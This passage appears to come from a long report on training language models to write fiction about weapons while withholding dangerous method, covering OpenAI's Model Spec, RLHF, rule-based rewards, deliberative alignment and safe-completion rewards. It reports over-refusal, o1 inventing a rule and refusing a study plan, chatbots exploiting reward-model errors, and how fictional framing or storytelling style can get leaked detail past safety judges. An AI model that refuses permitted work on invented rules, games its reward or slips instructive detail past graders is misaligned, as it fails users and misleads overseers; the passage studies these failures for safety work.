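- Procedural guidance covers what to do and how to do it. In a story, a character might carry out the whole process on the page.
- Troubleshooting covers why an attempt fails and how to put it right, which a novelist might want for a scene in which something goes wrong.
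- Sensitive-data disclosures could include private information about a real person whom a character is stalking.
- Ideation means coming up with ideas for wrongdoing. Every heist novel does this in a loose sense, so graders have to ask whether the idea is specific enough for someone to use.

Below the threshold, the policy has a middle category called "allowed (with restrictions)". For example, a model asked about the most effective strategies of car thieves can give a broad overview of commonly known methods. Under the old policy, the model could have refused outright. The overview would probably be enough for a crime writer, and a thief would learn very little from it.

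When a user states a harmful intent, the policy calls for a polite refusal, even of general information. OpenAI's stated reason is that helping would implicitly endorse the wrongdoing, not that it would provide uplift. For example, the model should refuse to calculate the volume of a sphere if the user says they are building a bomb of that shape and need to buy enough explosives. OpenAI also counts it as a violation if the model declines to help with a bomb but then gives the volume.

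A user's stated purpose can make the rule stricter, but a good purpose doesn't permit instructive detail. OpenAI rules out a "good cause" exception, even for research that seems legitimate. For fiction, a developer should add that only the user's own intentions count as a stated purpose. The model can continue a scene in which a character plans a massacre, leaving out the instructive detail, but it should stop helping if the user steps outside the story and describes a real plan.

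"Materially" leaves graders a good deal of discretion, which is tolerable for car theft, but OpenAI allows much less for CBRN weapons. *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, a commentary on the 2024 draft posted on LessWrong, recommended splitting the rule on dangerous information into one for catastrophic harm, including CBRN, and another for self-harm, because one of the two needed to be far more robust to workarounds. The same reasoning supports a separate rule for CBRN in fiction, since a developer can accept some inconsistency in how much a heist novel reveals but not in how much a story reveals about a mass-casualty weapon.

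### Fiction in the developers' published rules

OpenAI's 2025 text sorts disallowed content into three kinds, and a creative purpose has a different effect on each.

| Kind of content | Example | Can an artistic or historical purpose justify it? | Can the model rework text the user supplies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Sexual content involving minors | No | No |
| Restricted | Detailed steps for making a weapon | No | Yes, without adding or correcting dangerous detail |
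| Sensitive | Extreme gore | Yes, in a suitable context | Yes |

A war novelist can therefore get a gruesome battlefield scene from the model, but not instructions for making the weapons used in it. Readers could copy those instructions out of the book, whereas the gore affects them through the way it is written.

The weapons rule allows no exception for informational or historical questions, but it does not mention fiction, whereas the rule on sexual content involving minors applies "whether fictional or real". The weapons rule still covers novels by implication, since its only exception is for reworking text that the user has supplied. OpenAI also treats disguised versions of disallowed content, such as translations or ciphers, the same as the plain version, and a story could be considered another disguise. But a developer writing a policy for training would do better to name fiction and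 hypotheticals explicitly, because a model that has learned that art can justify gore might otherwise extend that exception to weapons.

OpenAI reorganised the *Model Spec* in October 2026 around five values, including minimising harm. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), this means respecting firm safety boundaries and accounting for the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions. A firm boundary still applies when the request is for fiction, and one foreseeable consequence of including a working procedure in a story is that somebody will use it.

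The revision probably left the weapons rule largely unchanged. OpenAI's notes on the August and October updates, collected in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), list changes to guidance on teenagers, memory, oversight, side effects and style, but not to the weapons rule. Mowshowitz also found no change to the company's "red lines", which include a ban on using its models to help create biological or nuclear weapons.

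In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI says that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. Fiction constantly creates such situations, and a model learns to handle them partly from examples. Mowshowitz's main criticism of the revision is that many of its new examples have obvious answers and don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. If that is right, the remedy for fiction would be to add pairs of examples near the boundary of what the model must withhold, such as two versions of a scene that differ only in whether the character explains how to fix a fault.

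Mowshowitz also contrasts OpenAI's document of principles and rules of action with the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models, which emphasises character and virtue. Rules make stories easier to grade, because graders can check a single scene against a rule about steps and amounts, whereas one scene is weak evidence of a model's character. But rule writers can't foresee every genre, and a model with sound judgment might recognise a procedure in a form that nobody had thought to list. A developer can combine the approaches by setting a few absolute limits and leaving everything else to judgment.

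Neither approach guarantees the behaviour it describes. OpenAI concedes in the October 2026 version of its Model Spec, as it did in 2025, that its released models don't yet fully follow it. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German news report on the update, concludes that using the models is the only way to find out how closely they follow it.

### A thriller scene

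Suppose a novelist asks for a chapter in which a man assembles a weapon in a rented basement. The novelist needs tension, a believable character and a sense of what will happen if he succeeds. Someone who wanted to build the weapon would need amounts, the order of the steps, the right conditions and a way to find faults. A model can write the chapter with everything the novelist needs and nothing the builder does. For example:

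*Dunn read the line a third time and still didn't trust it. Above him the landlord was dragging a chair across the kitchen floor. He had said he would be out until six. If he came down for the fuse box, Dunn would have to decide what to do about him, and he had liked the old man.*

The reader learns that Dunn is out of his depth, that he may be about to hurt someone he likes and that he is running out of time. The passage leaves out what the line in his notes says, which few readers would wonder about, so someone trying to build a weapon would learn nothing from it.

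Deleting parts of a longer draft can show which ones the story needs. Replacing every exact figure with "enough" or "a while" would remove the amounts and conditions a weapon builder would use, and most readers wouldn't notice. Cutting the landlord, Dunn's doubts and the threat to the city would ruin the chapter without removing anything the builder needs. When almost every sentence matters to only the novelist or only the builder, a model can leave out the builder's material without damaging the scene.

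The hardest thriller scenes to handle are usually those in which something goes wrong with the weapon. To make such a scene convincing, a model may explain what failed and how the character repaired it, which amounts to troubleshooting advice. Readers mostly need to know that the weapon failed, how much time is left and what the delay will lead to. A character can take the device apart, find his mistake and start again with ten minutes fewer without the text identifying the mistake. A model may also confuse the order of events with the order of the technical steps. The plot depends on who arrives when, which the model can describe precisely without giving the technical sequence.

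Some fans of technical thrillers enjoy accuracy, and a specialist might find the vague version of a scene unconvincing. But the loss is small, and a writer can make up most of it with workplace habits and jargon, the boredom of waiting, and experts' irritation with each other.

The novelist may also bring a finished chapter and ask for help with the prose. Under OpenAI's rule on supplied text, the model can correct the grammar or translate the chapter. It can't fill in missing steps, correct a dangerous instruction or look up the real method from a title or link the novelist provides.

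### Is the information already public?

Critics of strict rules point out that much of what a model withholds is in libraries or online. They argue that a refusal therefore inconveniences honest people without stopping dishonest ones, who can find the same information with a search engine.

The argument that a model needn't withhold information people can already get works well for general facts. Refusing to say which countries used a weapon, or roughly what it does to the body, protects nobody. OpenAI accepts a narrow version of the argument for text that users paste in, because they already have the passage and translating it adds very little risk.

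The argument that information is already public is much weaker for a complete procedure. Public information may be on the first page of search results, or it may be scattered across old documents, some of them wrong, that only a specialist could put in order. A person relying on those documents has to find each piece, recognise the correct version and fit the pieces together. Suppose the task has six steps and an untrained person has a 70% chance of getting each one right. If the chances are independent, that person has about a 12% chance of completing the whole task (0.7⁶ ≈ 0.12). If a model raises the chance for each step to 90% by selecting and correcting public information, the overall chance rises to about 53%. These numbers are invented, but they show how a model could more than quadruple someone's chance of success using only public information.

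The government tests that GAO described, in which chatbots turned existing information into attack plans within hours, give this reply some support. OpenAI's threshold for treating a model as highly capable in biology follows the same logic. *GPT-5*, OpenAI's safety report on that family of models, defines the threshold as meaningfully helping a novice to create severe biological harm, whether or not the information is new. OpenAI applied the extra safeguards to one GPT-5 model as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model had crossed the threshold. Critics can fairly object that a precaution is weaker evidence than a demonstration, so the argument depends partly on how well researchers can measure uplift.

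An exception for public information could also cover most of the weapons detail that developers want models to withhold, because models learn much of what they know from published text. OpenAI rejects similar reasoning about privacy and says a model should withhold a person's private details even if they are available somewhere online. A better rule would let the model state commonly known facts but not assemble them into a method, correct them or supply missing details.

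### Novelists, teachers and historians

Strict rules can also damage legitimate work. Writers have always written about war and murder, and students can't understand the twentieth century without learning about its weapons. If a company trains its model to avoid these subjects, it makes an editorial decision for millions of people. In its February 2025 announcement, *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, OpenAI emphasised the freedom to explore, debate and create. It ruled out instructions for building a bomb, but held that no idea is off limits for discussion.

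That distinction answers most of the objection. Without getting a procedure from the model, a novelist can still write about a poisoner's motives, victims and general methods, and a teacher can still explain why governments built chemical weapons and why most later agreed to ban them.

OpenAI lets a model quote extremist propaganda in a lesson about why it is harmful, provided that the model labels it and explains the harm. Exceptions like this strengthen the objection, because a teacher might reasonably ask why a weapons procedure can't appear in a lesson on the same terms. The cases differ because critical commentary changes how students understand a slogan but doesn't affect whether a procedure works.

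Withholding weapons detail deprives some people of information they need. A historian studying whether a failed weapons programme could have succeeded may need the detail that the model withholds, as may a chemistry teacher who wants to explain a past disaster properly. Yuan and colleagues' grading guide uses a request for a historical description of a bomb recipe as an example of a dual-use request. This is sensible because honest historians do ask such questions and the recipe could still work. When the user is anonymous, a model can give the historian the politics, the chronology and experts' published conclusions, but not the recipe.

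Developers can reduce this loss by checking people's credentials outside the conversation. In October 2026, OpenAI began offering GPT-6 Rosalind Research, a life sciences model with safeguards designed for biological work, only to approved organisations and users (announcement reproduced by Releasebot). Similar arrangements could serve a few weapons historians, but they would exclude independent scholars and wouldn't make sense for novelists, who rarely need the detail.

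A larger problem arises when models apply a reasonable rule too broadly and refuse the entire scene or lesson. Developers can measure this over-refusal and discourage it by stating in the policy what the model must provide. Parts of OpenAI's *Model Spec* do this by marking needless refusals as violations. For the chapter about Dunn, the policy should tell graders to mark down both a model that reveals the method and one that apologizes to the novelist without writing the chapter.

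## Training a model to refuse

A developer has to turn a written policy into examples and scores, because training changes a model's weights only through those. The basic procedure is to collect requests, pair them with good replies, fine-tune the model on the pairs, and then train it further on judgments about which of two replies is better. At each step, the examples or scores can leave out part of what the policy requires for fiction.

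### Collecting requests and writing refusals

The requests come from paid testers, records of real conversations or other language models. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes how researchers at OpenAI used a classifier to help gather about 6,700 conversations, some ending in a request for unsafe content and others in a request that the model should answer. Each conversation got a label for the kind of reply it called for: a brief refusal, a gentler refusal for someone in distress, or full compliance.

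The labels have to distinguish dangerous requests from harmless requests about grim subjects. Under the study's example policy, the model should write a story whose main character commits suicide, and should summarise the history of a crime. But labelling is error-prone. Human labellers agreed with 85% of the automatic labels that called for compliance. If a harmless war story is wrongly labelled for refusal, the model learns to refuse war stories.

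The developer then needs a reply for each request, and a simple method is to use stock refusals. *Characterizing Model-Native Skills* (2026) describes a training set that draws each refusal at random from 20 templates, so that the model doesn't just memorise one sentence. The set also includes two harmless requests for every harmful one.

Developers can also have a model write the refusals and keep only the acceptable ones, but this can remove the requests that most need to be in the data. In *Safety for Whom?* (2026), a study of training on political requests, generating one reply per request lost 8,009 requests, about 20% of the pool, while a more persistent strategy lost only 79. A model that tends to answer dangerous requests inside stories will probably fail to write acceptable refusals for them, so discarding its failures may leave very few of these requests in the training set.

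Fine-tuning on the finished pairs uses the same penalty as pre-training, −ln p, usually applied only to the tokens of the reply. Each pair contains a request and one good reply, but no bad replies and no label for which part of the request made a refusal appropriate.

### Preference training

Preference training adds a comparison between better and worse replies. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes an early version at Anthropic. Paid workers talked to a model and saw two replies at each turn. Workers testing helpfulness picked the better reply. Those testing safety tried to provoke harmful replies and picked the more harmful of the two, which the researchers treated as the worse one.

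A reward model learns from these choices to give each reply a score, r. The scores predict how likely a person is to prefer reply a to reply b:

P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(r_a − r_b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_a − r_b)).

If replies a and b have equal scores, the probability that a person prefers a is 0.5. It rises to about 0.88 if a scores 2 points more than b, and to about 0.98 if the gap is 4 points. The reward model's scores start out poor, and training improves them by reducing the penalty −ln P, where P is the probability the model gave to the choice people actually made. The penalty is 0.13 when the preferred reply scores 2 points higher than the other and 2.13 when it scores 2 points lower. The reward model's scores then guide the chatbot's reinforcement learning.

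The comparisons only determine which replies to a request are better and by how much. Adding 10 points to both scores leaves the predicted preference unchanged, so no particular score means "safe". The score also covers the whole reply. If a rater prefers one chapter to another, the choice doesn't show whether the rater objected to a paragraph of instructions or a dull ending. Raters who can't recognise a working procedure might prefer the chapter that contains one because it seems more vivid, and training would then encourage the model to include such procedures.

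Reinforcement learning also maximises the average reward, which can hide rare failures. Suppose a safe chapter earns 2 points and a chapter with instructive detail earns −2. A model that includes such detail in one of every 100 chapters averages 1.96, only 0.04 less than a model that never does. Bai, Jones and colleagues suggest in a footnote that penalising bad behaviour more strongly might improve a model's worst replies, and developers have good reason to do this for weapons detail.

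In the Anthropic study, the formula also subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. Wei and colleagues cited this kind of penalty as one source of the conflict between safety and natural-sounding text. But Anthropic multiplied the measured drift, typically below 100, by only 0.001, so the penalty was usually less than 0.1 points. Anthropic's researchers thought it might be unnecessary, and it probably did little to hold back safety training in that setup.

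A larger problem was that models could too easily score well on the safety prompts by recognising harmful requests and replying that they couldn't answer. Earlier in the project, many models gave the same exaggerated responses to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Workers had picked the more harmful reply at each turn, so the models learned what to avoid but had few examples of a really good response to learn from. The researchers partly fixed this by using more helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning.

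"Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback" shows that a rising reward can be misleading. The researchers split human comparisons of chatbot responses in half, trained a reward model on each half, and used one of them to train the chatbot. The two reward models gave similar scores at first, but after about 150,000 training samples the one used in training scored the chatbot higher than the other did, because the chatbot had begun to exploit its errors. A developer therefore can't treat a high reward on fictional requests as proof that the model withholds instructive detail.

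### Feedback from written principles

Human comparisons are expensive and reflect the raters' own preferences. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) found in *Constitutional AI* that Anthropic's earlier assistant had become evasive because crowdworkers rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests. The researchers replaced the human judgments about harm with a language model's, based on about ten written principles.

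The researchers started with a model trained only to be helpful and gave it requests designed to produce harmful replies. The model criticised each reply according to one of a set of principles and rewrote it, often several times. The researchers then fine-tuned a pre-trained model on the final versions. This new model produced pairs of replies, and a language model chose the better one in each pair according to a principle. The researchers trained a reward model on these choices and on human judgments about helpfulness, then used it for reinforcement learning. Crowdworkers preferred the resulting assistant to ones trained on human labels for harm, and it explained its objections instead of evading the question.

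This method makes the principles easy to read and change, but a broad principle leaves a lot to the judgment of the model applying it. Mu and colleagues criticize instructions such as choosing the less harmful response for this reason. A model following that instruction might prefer the gentler of two thriller chapters, even if neither contains instructive detail. That preference would discourage violence in fiction, which the policy allows, and teach the model being trained nothing about procedures.

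### Rewards built from specific rules

Mu and colleagues' alternative was to break the policy into small yes-or-no statements, such as "the reply contains an apology" or "the reply judges the user". A language model estimates the probability that each statement is true of a reply. A separate set of rules specifies which combinations are ideal, acceptable or unacceptable for each type of request. The total reward is

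R_total = R_helpful + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … ,

where R_helpful is the ordinary reward model's score, the φs are mostly those probabilities, and the ws are weights that determine how much each one counts.

For example, suppose a user asks for a harmless scene, and the ordinary reward model gives a polite refusal 1.0 and an adequate scene 0.8. The refusal wins. Now add a statement that the reply refuses, with a weight of −2, and let its probability be 0.95 for the refusal and 0.05 for the scene. The totals become −0.9 and 0.7, so the scene wins by 1.6 points. To choose the weights, the researchers used a penalty that disappears only when the better reply leads by at least 1 point:

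max(0, 1 + R_worse − R_better).

In this example, the penalty falls from 1.2 to zero.

The researchers needed only 518 human-labelled replies, which they used to refine the instructions for the grading model. They compared the model trained with this grader to one trained only for helpfulness and another trained on human safety ratings. People who knew the policy well graded the three models' replies.

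| Safety training | Replies with no unsafe content | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| None, helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| Human ratings | 100% | 84.7% |
| Rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% |

Mu and colleagues judge rule-based rewards the best of the three on a measure that weights the two errors equally. Equal weighting is reasonable for mildly harmful content, but not for CBRN weapons. On unsafe requests from real conversations, the rule-based model avoided unsafe content 96.0% of the time, compared with 99.8% for the model trained on human ratings. A developer could use stricter rules or weights for weapons, though this study didn't test a weapons policy.

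The human-ratings model in the table was the team's second attempt. The first refused every harmless request in the test set, and its tendency to refuse also gave it a perfect safety score. Raters had produced several replies to each request, but only a third of the harmless requests had a refusal ranked as a bad reply. The reward model's training data contained three times as many good refusals as bad ones, and the model gave refusals of harmless requests almost the same score as helpful answers. The safety data had this effect even though it made up only 1% of the training set. The researchers fixed the problem by adding a badly ranked refusal to every harmless request.

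A fiction dataset could fail in the same way. If raters never mark an apologetic refusal as a bad response to a harmless request for a chapter, the reward model is unlikely to learn to penalise one.

The rules also depend on how accurately the grading model checks them. Average accuracy on the yes-or-no statements ranged from 44% for the smallest grading model to 94% for the largest. Mu and colleagues acknowledge that explicit rules are harder to write for subjective tasks such as writing a good essay. Stories raise both problems, because their quality is subjective and a grading model can spot an apology much more easily than a usable technical step in dialogue.

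### Teaching the model the policy itself

In all these methods, the written policy helps produce labels or scores, but the model never learns its text. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) argues that a model must therefore infer the rules from examples, which is inefficient and produces poorly placed boundaries. It also argues that models make mistakes because they have to answer difficult requests immediately.

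Deliberative alignment, which OpenAI used for its o1 and o3 reasoning models, addresses both problems. OpenAI first trained a reasoning model to be helpful, without safety data. It then gave a model each safety-related request along with the relevant part of its safety policy, and recorded the chain of thought and answer. A judge model with access to the policy filtered out bad examples. OpenAI then removed the policy from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on the remaining examples, so the model had to learn to recall the policy and reason about it. Finally, OpenAI trained the model with reinforcement learning, using a reward model that had access to the policy.

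OpenAI (2024) reports in the system card for o1, the safety report published with the model, that o1 avoided unsafe output on 92% of a difficult set of requests, compared with 71.3% for GPT-4o. On XSTest, a public set of harmless requests with alarming wording, o1 answered 94% and GPT-4o 92.4%. When requests combined text with images, o1 was slightly less safe than GPT-4o on harmful ones (96% compared with 99%) but refused far fewer harmless ones. The models also differed in much more than their safety training, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the improvement came from learning the policy.

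A model that recalls a policy can get it wrong. OpenAI used a GPT-4o monitor to look for deception in about 102,000 of o1's responses to synthetic prompts, and 91 of the responses it flagged involved an invented rule. In one, o1 refused to help with a study plan for a university application because its reasoning had classed the task as academic cheating. The rate is low, at 0.09%, but it doesn't include every mistaken rule because the monitor was looking for deception. A model could similarly invent a rule against writing about war.

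Mowshowitz, in *On Deliberative Alignment*, was impressed by the results but pointed out that the jailbreaks in the tests had been designed for models without this training. Attackers would probably develop new ones aimed at the chain of thought. Reasoning can also go wrong without an attacker, as Yong and Bach found when models made up their own excuses. *Beyond SFT* (2025) found that models able to answer with or without a chain of thought were less safe when they used one.

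Other researchers have built open versions. For *STAR-1* (2025), they wrote policies for eight categories of harm, matched about 41,000 requests to them, and used the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 to generate the reasoning and answers. *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (2026) adds past cases to the written rules and reports less over-refusal and better resistance to attacks. Cases seem especially useful for fiction, because two contrasting scenes can show where the boundary lies more clearly than a general rule about instructions can.

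### What OpenAI's recent system cards describe

For GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI kept the two training stages of deliberative alignment but changed what the training rewarded. Yuan and colleagues explain that, besides complying or refusing, the model could now give a safe completion, an answer that leaves out the dangerous detail. OpenAI's *Update to GPT‑5 System Card*, published in December 2025 for GPT-5.2, describes the overall safety approach as largely the same.

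In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol both at responding safely to unsafe requests and at avoiding needless refusals. The improvement included severe cases where the danger came from the broader context rather than an explicit request. Many dangerous story requests fit that description, though OpenAI's claim isn't specifically about fiction. Before Astra's release, OpenAI also said it had trained the model to refuse harmful cybersecurity requests more reliably, alongside monitoring and other protections.

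OpenAI revised the alignment section of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to add that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. The same caution applies to a model that has passed tests on familiar kinds of story.

### Adding stories to the training data

A developer can prepare a model for fictional framings by rewriting labeled requests as scenes, hypotheticals or history lessons. People or another model can do the rewriting, and testers can add framings that caused earlier versions to fail. The label has to depend on the information requested, so a dangerous request keeps its label when it becomes part of a story.

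Harmless story requests are just as important. Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 story requests, and the model should refuse 950 of them. A model that refuses every request is right 95% of the time without considering their content. If half the requests are harmless, refusing them all is right only 50% of the time, so the model has to learn to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. The developer therefore needs all four kinds of example in this table.

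| | Asks for instructive detail | Does not ask for it |
|---|---|---|
| Direct request | Withhold the method | Explain why governments banned the weapon |
| Story | Withhold the method | Write the tense scene in the basement |

Comparing the two rows teaches the model that putting a method in a story doesn't make it acceptable. The model also learns from comparing the two columns that a user can ask for a story about a weapon without asking for a method.

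Adding ordinary harmless questions to the training data isn't enough to stop a model from refusing harmless fiction. The dataset in *Characterizing Model-Native Skills* has twice as many harmless requests as harmful ones, but the harmless requests are plain questions, while some of the harmful ones are jailbreaks. In this dataset, an elaborate framing is therefore a reliable sign that the model should refuse. That suits a controlled experiment on choosing jailbreak examples, but a chatbot trained the same way might learn to refuse novelists. Claude v1.3's refusal of harmless role play may have had a similar cause.

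*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) provides evidence for matching harmless training requests more closely to harmful ones. The researchers identified wording in harmful training requests that could trigger refusals and used it to write harmless requests. Training with 248 of these matched examples gave a better balance between safety and over-refusal than training with about 22,000 examples from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. In one test on a Llama 2 model, the Alpaca data sharply increased refusals of harmless requests, while the matched data kept them much lower. The study matched trigger wording in general rather than stories, but the same reasoning supports pairing each dangerous story with a harmless one of similar genre, length and vocabulary.

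### Does refusal carry over to new framings?

No training set can include every kind of story, so the model has to apply what it learned to framings it hasn't seen. The evidence that it will is mixed. Claude v1.3's resistance to role play didn't extend to other kinds of attack. OpenAI says deliberative alignment generalises strongly to situations outside the training data, but Mowshowitz's point about older jailbreaks applies here too.

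*Safety for Whom?* shows how a model can appear to generalise simply by refusing more. Training Qwen3-8B to refuse harmful political requests raised its refusal rate on them from 9% to 85% and reduced unsafe answers to other kinds of harmful request from 26% to 0.1%. But the model also refused 74% of the harmless but alarming-sounding requests in XSTest, up from 2%. Tests of whether refusal carries over to new stories should therefore include harmless stories in the same framings.

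Further training may weaken a model's refusals without removing its ability to recognise harm. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) fine-tuned three coding models on harmful data until they answered most harmful requests. A simple classifier reading their hidden states could still separate harmful from harmless requests. In the later layers, it scored the harmful request higher in more than 97% of pairs of harmful and harmless requests. Recognition is therefore poor evidence that a model will refuse in a new framing. Fine-tuning a safe model for another purpose, such as writing novels, could also weaken its refusals even if it still recognises harm.

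None of these studies isolates fiction. A developer could learn more by leaving an entire genre, such as alternative history, out of training and then testing the model on dangerous and harmless requests in that genre.

### What a choice between complying and refusing leaves out

Even a well-balanced set of stories can't fix a training target that allows only two responses. According to Yuan and colleagues, the original form of deliberative alignment generated its examples by instructing the model to decide whether to comply or refuse and then answer accordingly.

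If a training dataset labels each request only "refuse" or "comply", the label applies to the entire request, even if only a few sentences of the response would be dangerous. Suppose a novelist asks for a technically convincing 2,000-word chapter in which a character assembles a weapon. If the label is "refuse", the model learns to deny the novelist the whole chapter. If the label is "comply", the model may learn to include the method. The best response is a complete chapter without the method, but the dataset has no example of it.

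A mistake can be serious because a model trained in this way has learned little about what to leave out once it decides to comply. In the published excerpts of o3's reasoning about the two pyrotechnics questions, the model discussed the policy before refusing one. It went straight to working out an answer to the other because nothing in that request prompted it to consult the policy it had learned.

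The gentler refusals in Mu and colleagues' policy are kinder to someone in distress, and the Constitutional AI assistant explains its objections, but neither reply gives a novelist the chapter they asked for. To teach a model to write that chapter without explaining how to make the weapon, the training data has to include chapters that leave out the method, and the reward has to depend on what the chapter contains.

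## Training a model to answer without the dangerous detail

OpenAI's *safe-completion training*, introduced with GPT-5 in August 2025, is the best-documented attempt to teach a model to write a chapter for a novelist while leaving out the dangerous method. Yuan and colleagues compare it with training that only teaches a model when to refuse.

### One request in two wordings

Yuan and colleagues motivate the method with the two pyrotechnics questions, which were alike in substance even though o3 answered one and refused the other. Neither reply was good, because either a fireworks crew or someone building a bomb could use the information. The full answer would have given a bomb builder everything they needed, and the refusal would not have helped a fireworks crew at all.

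The researchers then gave GPT-5 the question that o3 had answered. In its chain of thought, GPT-5 classified the request as seeking highly actionable instructions. It declined to give the figures, explained why, and referred the user to the safety standards and manufacturers' documents for licensed displays. It also offered to draft questions for a supplier.

GPT-5 was therefore stricter than o3 on this question, although people sometimes take safe completion to mean a looser policy. Yuan and colleagues say in a summary for OpenAI's website that the training encourages models to be more conservative about possibly unsafe content even when they comply. But they published GPT-5's reply to only one of the two questions, so the case doesn't show that GPT-5 treats both wordings alike.

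### Three kinds of reply

Training begins with example replies, which OpenAI produces much as it did for deliberative alignment. The main change is that the model learns to choose among three kinds of reply instead of only complying or refusing. The last column of this table applies Yuan and colleagues' definitions to fiction, which they don't do.

| Reply | When the model should give it | What a novelist might get |
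|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | The request is harmless | A battle scene, written as requested |
| Safe completion | The policy restricts some of the content | A full chapter about a man assembling a weapon, without the method |
| Refusal with redirection | The model can't safely fulfil even part of the request | A short explanation and an offer to write the scene another way |

The model still has to choose one kind of reply for the whole request, and it can choose the wrong one. A request for a chapter about a chemical weapon could fall into either of the last two rows, depending on whether the model treats it mainly as a story with some forbidden content or mainly as a forbidden subject.

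Redirection can also give the user little help. In the one training example that Yuan and colleagues print in full, a user asks about stealing a pair of earbuds. The model declines, mentions the legal consequences and suggests saving up for them. That is a reasonable reply to someone considering shoplifting, but an equivalent reply would not help a novelist write a chapter.

### Multiplying helpfulness by safety

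Most of what is new comes in reinforcement learning. For each request, the model generates replies and two reward models score them. One gives a safety score, s, from 0 to 1. A reply that follows the policy gets 1, a severe or definite violation gets 0, and a borderline, minor violation gets something in between. The other gives a helpfulness score, h, also from 0 to 1. The reward is their product:

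r = h × s.

A reply is directly helpful if it does what the user asked, and indirectly helpful if it serves the user's underlying goals, for example by giving a well-reasoned refusal and useful alternatives. The reward model combines both kinds of helpfulness in one score. Both reward models receive only the request and the final reply, so this reward doesn't penalise anything in the chain of thought.

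Suppose a novelist asks for a chapter in which a character assembles a weapon. With invented scores, four possible replies might earn these rewards:

| Reply | h | s | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chapter with the full procedure | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Chapter without usable steps | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Chapter that leaks some usable detail | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.36 |

The chapter without usable steps scores much higher, so training makes replies like it more likely. A reply with the full procedure gets no reward, however well written, because its quality score is multiplied by zero.

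Adding the scores would not have this effect. The sums are 1.0 for the full procedure, 1.1 for the refusal, 1.8 for the safe chapter and 1.3 for the leak. The safe chapter still comes first, but the full procedure scores almost as high as the refusal, so a developer who adds scores has to weight them carefully. *When Reasoning Is Not Enough* (2026), which trains models that handle both images and text to ask clarifying questions, weights the safety term so that it always outweighs the others, and subtracts a separate penalty for refusing harmless requests. *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) varies the points with the request. A safe answer earns up to 1.5 points on a harmful request but only 0.5 on a merely sensitive one, where the model can earn another point by complying.

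Multiplication also has a weakness. In the table, the leaking chapter earns 0.36 and the bare refusal only 0.1, so if the model can't yet write a good chapter without the method, this reward pushes it to leak a little rather than refuse. That may be acceptable for a heist story, but not for a story about a mass-casualty weapon.

For CBRN weapons, a developer could give a safety score of 0 to any response that contains usable detail. A chapter that leaked such detail would then get no reward, and a refusal would score higher. But a chapter with one usable detail would score the same as a chapter with the whole procedure, so the model would not be rewarded for leaking less. It would have to write some chapters with no usable detail, either by chance or by learning from the fine-tuning examples, before the reward could encourage more of them.

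### When the story fools the grader

This works only if the safety score is accurate. Suppose the leaking chapter is so absorbing, or works its technical detail into dialogue so naturally, that the safety reward model gives it 0.95 instead of 0.4. Its reward rises to 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855, slightly above the safe chapter's 0.8, so training would favour leaking. The developer would see the average reward rise and might conclude that the model was getting better at safe fiction.

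Even a smaller error in the safety score can favor the leak. At a helpfulness of 0.9, the leak gets the higher reward whenever its safety score is above about 0.89. Occasional mistakes matter much less than consistent ones. If the reward model sometimes gives the leak 0.95 and otherwise gives it 0.4, the leak has the higher average reward only if the mistake occurs in more than about 89% of cases. A grader that randomly misses a fifth of leaks would therefore still train the model in the right direction. A grader that nearly always misses leaks in one style, such as a character's reminiscences, would train the model to leak in that style. Reinforcement learning tends to produce models that exploit such errors in the reward model, as happened with a chatbot in Anthropic's early work.

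Judge models are likely to have gaps of this kind. *Know Thy Judge* (2025) separately tests how well safety judges classify answers rewritten in a storytelling style. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports, from a review of earlier work, that small changes of style can substantially increase the share of unsafe answers that judges miss.

A developer can at least tell the judge to ignore the fictional framing. The safety judge in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) scores an answer from 0 to 100 by how much operational help it gives towards a harmful goal. It counts working instructions as harmful even with a disclaimer or a fictional framing, and it counts an answer that only mentions a forbidden topic as safe. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) tells its judge to assess the content and disregard any claims in the answer about its own safety, which should help when a chapter opens by saying that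 its details are invented. With either instruction, the judge may still fail to recognise a step that would work.

The helpfulness score can also be wrong. *Jev-as-a-Reward* checks separately whether an answer refuses the request, and it defines refusing to include "answering only a sanitized different question". A judge applying that definition might decide that the user had really asked for the method and count the chapter about Dunn as a refusal. If a helpfulness reward model scored the safe chapter 0.4 for being evasive, the chapter's reward in the table above would fall to 0.4, barely above the leak's.

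A polite refusal could also score too high. If a refusal with some plot suggestions earned 0.85 for indirect helpfulness, it would score higher than the finished chapter. Rewarding indirect helpfulness makes sense when someone asks for advice on stealing earbuds, but for fiction, the developer should make sure a safe chapter always scores higher than an offer to write one.

### How safe completion compared with refusal training

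Yuan and colleagues compared two pairs of models. For the controlled pair, they trained two models with a setup resembling o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI reasoning model. Both had the same architecture, the same amount of safety training and otherwise the same training data, but one was trained to comply or refuse and the other had safe-completion training. The production pair was o3 and the reasoning version of GPT-5.

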